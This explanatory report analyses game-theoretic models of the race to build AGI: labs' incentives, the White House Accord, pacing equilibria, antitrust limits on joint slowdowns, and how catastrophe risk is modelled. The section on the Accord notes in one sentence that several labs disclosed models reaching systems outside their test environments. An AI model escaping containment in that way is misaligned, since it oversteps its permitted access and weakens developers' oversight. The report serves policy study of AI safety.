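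The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a safety benefit to justify giving up any private gain, including a better chance of the prize. This has little effect without the contest, because labs then have little private gain to give up. If labs counted the whole hazard, the contest would still give them a reason to push ahead, but they would weigh that reason against the full hazard. Neither cause alone would lead labs to put more than 3.1% of their computing power into research.

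This affects the choice between remedies. Tan proposed either making whoever deploys AGI liable for the harm to others or dividing the prize so that being first mattered less. In Gan's calibration, making labs take the whole hazard into account would still leave a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, while a prize that didn't depend on speed would lower it to about one in eight.

That ranking holds only if the danger is very high. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of that reduction if it disappears before the neglected hazard and 20% if it disappears after. Its average share is 44%, so the neglected hazard is on average the larger cause.

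### Which numbers are assumptions

The numbers in the table's racing row are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. Gan then chose the value of κ that produces that share in the model. Gan attributes to the contest any speed that discounting and the neglected hazard cannot explain, so the contest's large role partly reflects the speed Gan assumed.

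The model's estimate of the effect of safety research also comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors measured each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research must reduce the hazard. Gan also makes assumptions about the growth of computing power, the discount rate, the size of the prize and the extent to which AI speeds up its own development. From these inputs, the model calculates the effects of changing the rules of the race.

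Those results depend heavily on how much a head start helps. If it helped half as much, racing labs would put 8% of their computing power into research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it helped twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81%.

If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, discounting and the neglected hazard are enough to push labs past the assumed 50%, even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

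The case for the 69 months of delay also depends on safety research making steady progress. Without progress, an extra month would only prolong the danger, and Gan finds that labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### More labs, and one careful lab

In Gan's calibration, as in the earlier models, more competitors usually mean more danger. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. That chance rises to 75% with three labs and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, so the result doesn't depend on either assumption.

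One lab that slowed down alone would lead its rivals to slow down only partly. If it cut its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level under the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of this improvement would come from the careful lab's own restraint, because the chance would fall to 61% even if its rivals didn't respond.

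The careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. Milder restraint by one lab has a similarly limited effect. If one lab limits research to 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if every lab does.

Rivals may speed up when one lab slows down a little. With three labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline is at that boundary, so rivals don't react to a very small change. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope that one firm's commitment would slow the rest, but this result suggests that it may do so only when the prize is large enough.

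A promise by all three labs to slow down together would also fail without enforcement. Once they had slowed to the common rule's pace, another month of delay would be worth only 0.25% to the industry, below the 8.25% at which a racing lab stops slowing, so each lab would do better to speed up again. In Gan's model, though, the labs choose one pace for the whole period, so they cannot punish one that cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows two firms to respond to each other as they go, which can make pacing an equilibrium.

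### What open publication would do

In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the common rule's pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would not help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others and give them the same dangerous capabilities at the same time. A lab deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh an earlier arrival for everyone against more danger for everyone, the same trade-off on which the common rule is based.

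Armstrong and colleagues found that races usually become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. Gan's result is compatible with this, because publishing a finding gives rivals the capability itself. If a lab announced only its progress, the race would continue. For the same reason, monitoring how much computing power labs devote to safety would not have the same effect as open publication.

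In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and either would restore some of the competition between them. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too. If those rivals were less careful, a policy that slowed one country's labs could speed up more dangerous labs abroad.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

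The signatories agreed that companies developing the most advanced models should have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
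4. An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and oversees the response.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord's measures could later become law, but it imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

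Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before by speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since each lab would still set its own pace.

The audits could reduce risk if they led labs to do more safety work, but labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put the other 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. Under a common rule, the chance would be 4.1% with the same safety effort. If audits instead made safety research more productive, a faster race would cancel 26% to 34% of the improvement.

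But labs that devote 25% of their computing power to safety and 75% to research have none left for customers. They can do this in the model because revenue during the takeoff period doesn't count towards their payoff. Real labs have to pay for their data centres, so they would probably offset less of the extra safety than Gan calculates. Gan also doesn't assess how well the audits would work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

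### Whether a common rule protects incumbents

Labs could try to agree among themselves on a pace, but if they are competitors, agreeing to slow down might break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that many forms of safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but that labs avoid serious cooperation because they cannot be sure it would be legal. It proposes legislation to reduce this uncertainty. Gan thinks the law could treat agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them would be harmless.

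A government rule would avoid that problem, but it could still protect the companies that helped write it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that technology firms which call for regulation often shape the rules to entrench themselves and keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. In the classic statement of the idea, George Stigler wrote that industries generally acquire regulation and benefit most from it. Capture can happen even without bad faith, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that heavy compliance costs can protect large labs because no one else can afford them.

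Smaller companies already have complaints of this kind. In August 2026, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies led to a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy.

The models of AI races cannot be used to answer this objection, because they leave out most of the benefits of competition. Gan omits prices and the benefits to customers. In all three models, having fewer labs usually lowers the risk, so a rule that drove small labs out of business would seem an improvement. A large lab that wanted to exclude its rivals could make the same argument.

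A company's calls for regulation also don't reveal its motives. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This motive is self-interested, but it doesn't depend on excluding competitors. A firm that wanted protection from new competitors might make the same public statements.

The design of a rule matters more than who supports it. An audit system with large fixed costs burdens small labs the most. A limit on the share of computing power used for research restricts the largest lab the most in absolute terms, and it could exempt labs too small to build dangerous models. But it would still tend to preserve the labs' initial ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. If a limit applied only above some level of capability, labs might race to pass that level before the rule took effect, or hide their progress,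 as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns.

A regulator with enough power to control the pace of every lab could also abuse that power, by punishing labs that fell out of political favour or using safety reports to spy on their capabilities. And if only some countries adopted strict rules, dangerous development could move to the places with the weakest rules.

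## The case that labs can slow down out of self-interest

On July 28, 2026, people who worked at the AI labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (full text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

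In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the slowdown itself. Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting progress. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. But limits on speed would require companies to coordinate, and he warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, responded favourably.

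Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals paused. If Anthropic meant what it said and its rivals share this preference, the labs are in a coordination game.

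Labs might prefer mutual restraint for reasons such as conscience, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, finds that profit alone can be enough. Gan, who models labs that fix their pace in advance, found instead that competing labs would race.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). They see each other's capabilities and can change speed at any moment. A firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability.

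A safety threshold is the highest level of AI capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

The risk depends only on the more capable firm. While that firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it is above, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard rate may rise as the firm moves further above the threshold. If the firm pauses, the danger continues until the threshold rises to the level of its existing systems.

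Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

They compare two ways of playing this game. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation. In the pacing profile, a firm's speed depends on where it stands:

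- **Level with its rival:** it races up to the threshold and then keeps to speed g, which holds it there. If both firms are already somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above, they race.
- **Behind:** it races until it catches up.
- **Ahead:** it chooses when to let the rival catch up. It may slow down at once, or race to some distance above the threshold and then pause. If the threshold is too far behind, it races for ever.

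The follower's racing is less reckless than it sounds, because it adds no danger while the leader is still ahead, and a slower follower would give the leader less reason to wait.

### When pacing pays more than racing

Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster threatens at hazard rate λ. With a discount rate of r, the two futures are worth these multiples of current annual profit:

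- Pacing together: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]
- Racing together: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the extra danger from racing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth. With α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and g = 0.5, racing makes profits grow by 5% a year instead of 2.5%, so both firms do better by pacing if the hazard is at least 2.5% a year. If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

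A firm that raced forever from this position would always be at the frontier, because its rival cannot go faster. It would face the same danger as in a joint race and earn at least as much. Each firm can therefore secure the value of a joint race whatever the other does, so neither will keep to a slower pace that is worth less to it than a joint race.

If pacing is worth more to the firms than racing, the rival's response makes pacing stable. As soon as one firm pulls ahead, the other races too, so cheating gains almost no lead. This works even in a Markov-perfect equilibrium, where players respond only to the current state and ignore history, because the cheater's extra capability is part of that state.

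Fudenberg and Koh extend the result to a much wider class of profit functions. They prove that, if the hazard stays below a certain ceiling, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to a joint race at every level of capability they will reach. That preference would not be enough in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but here the firms can enforce pacing with a grim trigger.

### Racing, pacing or either

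The condition above compares two outcomes for both firms together. Whether each outcome is an equilibrium is a separate question that depends on two cutoffs. The first cutoff, for pacing, is the same (1 − g)(α − β), because a firm that cheats can count on little more than the value of a joint race.

The second cutoff, for racing, is higher. It applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. The rival's progress costs the leader β either way. The leader therefore prefers to keep racing unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 5% a year in the example.

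The table adds a discount rate of 10%. Values are multiples of current annual profit.

| Hazard per year | Racing together | Pacing together | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing only |
| 4% | 11.1 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 13.3 | Pacing only |

At 1%, the firms have nothing to negotiate, since both earn more by racing. At 8%, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never does, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than the lead it loses. In the middle row, the firms face a coordination game.

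A leader in this middle region may have good reason to try slowing down, even if it doubts that its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader starts at the threshold with a small lead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 times its initial rate of profit. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and, by their formulas, 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. A 17% chance of the rival joining in would therefore be enough to justify trying.

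Firms that wait too long can come to prefer racing to pacing. Suppose the firms are level but have already passed the threshold, with the 4% hazard of the table's middle row. To get back to safety, they have to stop growing and remain in danger until the threshold catches up. With these numbers, they would pause for up to about 3.2 years, but if reaching safety took longer, they would prefer to race for ever. At g = 0.5, they reach that limit when the frontier is about 1.6 years of full-speed progress above the threshold.

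### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress lets firms move faster while pacing, so they give up less growth. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 2.5% to 0.5% and the other from 5% to 1%. If the hazard jumped to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passed the threshold, fast enough safety progress would rule out the racing equilibrium.

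The hazard might instead start at zero and rise in proportion to the gap. Faster safety progress then has a second effect, which is to make the race itself less dangerous by slowing the growth of the gap. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is stronger, so pacing still becomes easier to sustain, but racing remains possible because of the second.

With a discount rate of 10% and g at 0.5, racing is an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by no more than about 1.3 percentage points per unit of capability above the threshold. This limit falls towards 0.5 points as g approaches 1. If the hazard rises by less than 0.5 points per unit, labs could remain stuck in a race however fast safety research advanced. Funding safety research would reduce what labs give up by slowing down, but they would still need a way to change what they expect from one another.

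### How much risk an equilibrium can carry

The racing and pacing profiles are only two of the possibilities. If firms can respond to the whole history of the game, there may be many other equilibria, as the folk theorem would suggest. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for a limit on the probability of disaster by any given date that holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. They find one when firms start level at the threshold, g is above one half, and r is above α.

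The proof starts from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself. A firm can race, but it may do better to pause and let its rival lead. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has reason to be cautious, and that caution protects the firm that paused. The rival can expect the same protection when the roles are reversed. Each step of this reasoning raises the guaranteed payoff a little, up to a limit. If a course of play is so dangerous that the firms' average profits would fall below this guarantee, at least one firm would abandon it, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

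This bound offers limited reassurance because, wherever an all-out race is an equilibrium, no valid bound can be lower than the risk of that race. With α at 0.10 and g at 0.6, racing is an equilibrium at any hazard up to 4% a year, and a 4% hazard gives a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. The bound can fall below the risk of an all-out race only at higher hazards, where racing is no longer an equilibrium.

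Cooperation between the firms may not be safe either. If they are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing, while everyone else bears the danger. In the earlier example, a discount rate of 6% and a hazard of 3% would be enough to make taking turns more profitable.

### How well the model fits real labs

The cutoff of 2.5% a year looks easy to reach because the model assumes that profits respond slowly to progress. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, as they might be in a boom, the cutoff would be 25% a year. With those values, firms would also have to discount the future by more than 50% a year, because otherwise the value of an endless race would be infinite. The model seems better suited to a mature market than to an industry whose revenue multiplies every year.

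The firms also care only about their own profits. A hazard of 2% a year is below the cutoff in the original example, so both firms would race, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be 18%. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they gave any weight to society's losses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is a hazard of about 1.1% a year, so two firms that believed this figure and cared only about profit would still race in the example.

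In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and both firms know where it is. In reality, the labs do much of the safety research themselves and disagree about how much is enough. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If safety research needs capable models, a lab that holds back capabilities may also slow the threshold's rise. But a lab that moved staff from capabilities to safety could speed it up, which the model also leaves out.

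The model assumes that no level of capability ends the race, so a firm that has fallen behind still earns profits and can catch up if the leader slows down. If one lab could reach a decisive system before its rivals responded, their threat to race would come too late to deter it. The model also assumes that rivals can see each other's progress, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when they see it only after a delay.

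There are more than two leading labs, and the most capable one determines the danger for all of them. A single lab that estimated the hazard to be below its own cutoff for slowing down would race, and the others could not restore safety by slowing down themselves. The July statement had many signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Foreign labs raise the same difficulty. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model competition within and between countries at the same time.

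Some evidence suggests that a lab can accept at least a small delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in November that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Karpf considered Anthropic the leader at the time of the September essay, and in the pacing profile the leader slows down near the threshold. The profile also requires rivals to slow down once they catch up, and one company's delay cannot show whether they will.

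*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a different reason why self-interest might favour care. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company attract staff and customers, so its rivals copy them. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. In the model, a careful firm's only gain is a lower risk of disaster, so a commercial reward would make pacing easier to sustain. But a rival gives up much less by adopting a popular safety practice than by forgoing months of progress, and Amodei himself wants legislation to set speed limits.

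### Whether competition law allows a joint slowdown

If the labs are in the middle region, they need to change their expectations of one another, most obviously by making an agreement. American competition law may prohibit this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harms. But they condemn some kinds automatically, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

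A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

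The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. An option with intermediate risk is for each lab to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, which would test its models and trigger pauses. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties help maintain a pause, but are also evidence that the competitors have made an agreement.

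Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy is presumably among the legally safer arrangements, because each firm only responds to what it sees the other do. But it would be hard to start, since firms that are already racing would have to begin pacing at about the same time without discussing it. Even public statements may be risky. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's first essay, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement rather than simply voicing similar opinions.

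AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

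The model helps explain why this suspicion is hard to dispel. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α exceeds β and that development costs nothing, so the firms would lose money by slowing down if there were no danger. If β were larger than α, each firm's progress would hurt its rival more than it helped the firm, and both would earn more by slowing down even if AI were safe. The same would be true if slowing down saved enough on data centres. An agreement to avoid a disaster could then have the same terms as an ordinary cartel, and a regulator would have to judge the danger to tell them apart.

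The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a proposed arrangement. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

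Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring labs to stop when their models pass specified capability thresholds, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. But he considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Such a statute would also replace voluntary restraint with a common rule, even if each lab were willing to slow down for its own profit.

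## How existential risk enters the models

The arguments for racing, for a moratorium and for pacing rest on much the same game theory but make different assumptions about catastrophe. Some modellers treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival, while others treat it as many times worse. They also differ on whether the risk occurs once or accumulates month by month. These assumptions can determine whether restraint is stable before anyone considers evidence about AI.

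### Five ways to write down a catastrophe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that are complete enemies consider human extinction just as bad as coming second. Such a team still has some reason to be careful, because it would lose the prize if it won and caused a disaster. But learning that a disaster would kill everyone would not make it more careful.

Roussel and colleagues deliberately removed this limit, so that the cost of losing control, C, can exceed the value of winning. If C is set back to 0 and the winner takes all, catastrophe and defeat have the same payoff. For two evenly matched states with the 15% risk used earlier, a mutual pause is stable only if C is at least 1.59, so at C = 0 racing is the only equilibrium, even if both governments know about the risk. A mutual pause gives each state an even chance of a safe victory, but by the model's formulas, a state that valued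 catastrophe at 0 would keep to the pause only if the risk reached almost 50%.

The fixed shared cost c in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues also has no upper limit. But no value of c gives a country a reason to hold back once its rival has started, whereas a large enough C does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Other models use a hazard rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so the loss equals what those profits would have been worth. Gan treats the labs' stakes the same way. Firms in these models respond when a disaster becomes more likely, but they give no more weight to one that would kill everyone than to one that would only bankrupt the industry.

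Finally, the risk can fall only on the player that takes it. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a player that skips safety precautions moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when the setback spreads to other players. A likely reason is that a careful player in a short race against a reckless one was going to miss the prize anyway, so it has little left to lose. In an extinction it would lose much more than its winnings, so this result doesn't show that modellers can safely ignore the harm to others.

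| How the loss is written | Model | Effect of making a catastrophe worse |
|---|---|---|
| Zero payoff, no worse than total defeat | Armstrong and colleagues | None, because the payoff stays at zero |
| Fixed cost to both if either races | Abraham and colleagues | Mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does mutual racing |
| Cost that can exceed the value of winning | Roussel and colleagues | Mutual restraint becomes stable, and eventually racing does not |
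| Hazard rate that ends everyone's profits | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*; Gan | None beyond the profits at stake; only a higher hazard favours restraint |
| Setback for the unsafe player | Han and colleagues | None beyond that player's gains; only a likelier setback favours safety |

### When slowing down raises the risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable situation, such as living on a planet that an asteroid might hit, and it accumulates as long as the situation lasts. Step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

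Gan's model contains both state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, and it accrues every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Suppose the state hazard at some level is 0.01 a month, and advancing to the next level adds 0.10 however long it takes. Developers who spend ten months at that level before advancing face a cumulative hazard of 0.20, while those who spend twenty months there face 0.30. Slowing down raises the risk in this example, and could lower it only if people used the extra time to reduce one or both hazards.

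In Gan's model, safety research reduces both hazards at every later level, so a month's pause lowers the total risk if it reduces later hazard by more than the month itself adds. That balance shifts as development continues. The figures below come from Gan's formulas for labs that have been racing at full speed, with computing power held constant during the pause.

| Start of a one-month pause | Hazard added | Later hazard removed |
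|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| After 15 months | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| After 18 months, at the end | 0.57 | 0 |

A pause that starts in about the sixteenth month or later does more harm than good, because by then the systems are so dangerous to keep running that developers do better to finish quickly. A pause that also took the most dangerous systems out of use would avoid much of this harm.

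*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) often favours nearly the opposite timing, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The two views are compatible only if a finished but undeployed system is fairly safe to keep, or in Gan's terms, has a low state hazard.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general case for speed. It begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it can't raise the total. A permanent halt eventually leads to catastrophe, since even a hazard of 0.1% a year compounds to a 63% chance over a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition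 in 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect growth to make societies more careful. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

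But this result applies when all technology speeds up together, including the technology that protects people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves independently, so speeding up only the dangerous technology can turn a future that people might survive into certain catastrophe. Advocates of pacing have this situation in mind, and the safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety work would slow down along with capabilities.

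Speed has no such advantage against step risk. If each new technology is a separate gamble with fixed odds, developing them faster means taking the same gambles sooner. The overall odds improve only if development stops before the later gambles.

Most models of a moratorium assume that waiting carries no risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that delay prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, including some that a controlled superintelligence might prevent. The relevant figure for a government is how much racing adds to the risk it would face anyway. If racing carried a 15% risk and a long pause carried a 5% risk from other causes, racing would add 10 percentage points.

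### Whose loss counts

How much a decision-maker stands to lose in a catastrophe also depends on what they value. A firm that cares only about profit can lose no more than its future profits. A political leader might care mainly about staying alive or about the next election. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party plays its own game for power on a four-year cycle, which can favour decisions that harm the country in the long run.

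Bostrom's simplest model shows how the choice might look to someone who cares only about people already alive. He takes their average remaining life to be 40 years. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would then lengthen the average life if the chance x that it killed everyone satisfied

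(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x below about 97%. A leader with 15 years left to live would break even at almost 99%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The 97% is a break-even point for average lifespan, not an acceptable level of risk. The calculation gives the thousandth year of one person's life the same weight as the next year of someone else's, and it leaves out the option of waiting for safer technology. When Bostrom adds that option, launching at once is still best if the initial risk is low, and otherwise the best delay is usually under ten years. Still, the calculation suggests why an ageing ruler might accept a risk that would horrify the people he rules.

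A government that counts its citizens' lives has much more to lose. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

This gives a rough idea of how large the prize in the RAND model would have to be. In the earlier example, racing alone raised a country's chance of arriving first by 20 percentage points. If it also added 1 point to the risk of extinction, the prize would have to be worth about six years of American GDP to justify racing, or 88 years if it added 15 points. These figures are extrapolations, because the agencies' values come from much smaller risks. A government that expected a rival's victory to mean permanent subjugation might think the prize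 was that large, but ordinary economic gains could hardly justify racing.

An impartial planner would also count future generations. Jones models a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even if the planner counts only people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Adding future people equal in number to the present population, each with twice as much life ahead of them as today's average American, raises this to 29.5%. If the risk is only 0.1%, a government that counts only the living does best to spend nothing.

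### How much risk the benefits could justify

Even a world government with no rivals would have to decide how much danger to accept for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a technology that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a constant yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

v < g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should go on using AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

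How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, often written as γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 33%. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and v reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, g / δ is only 5, and society should not use the technology at all.

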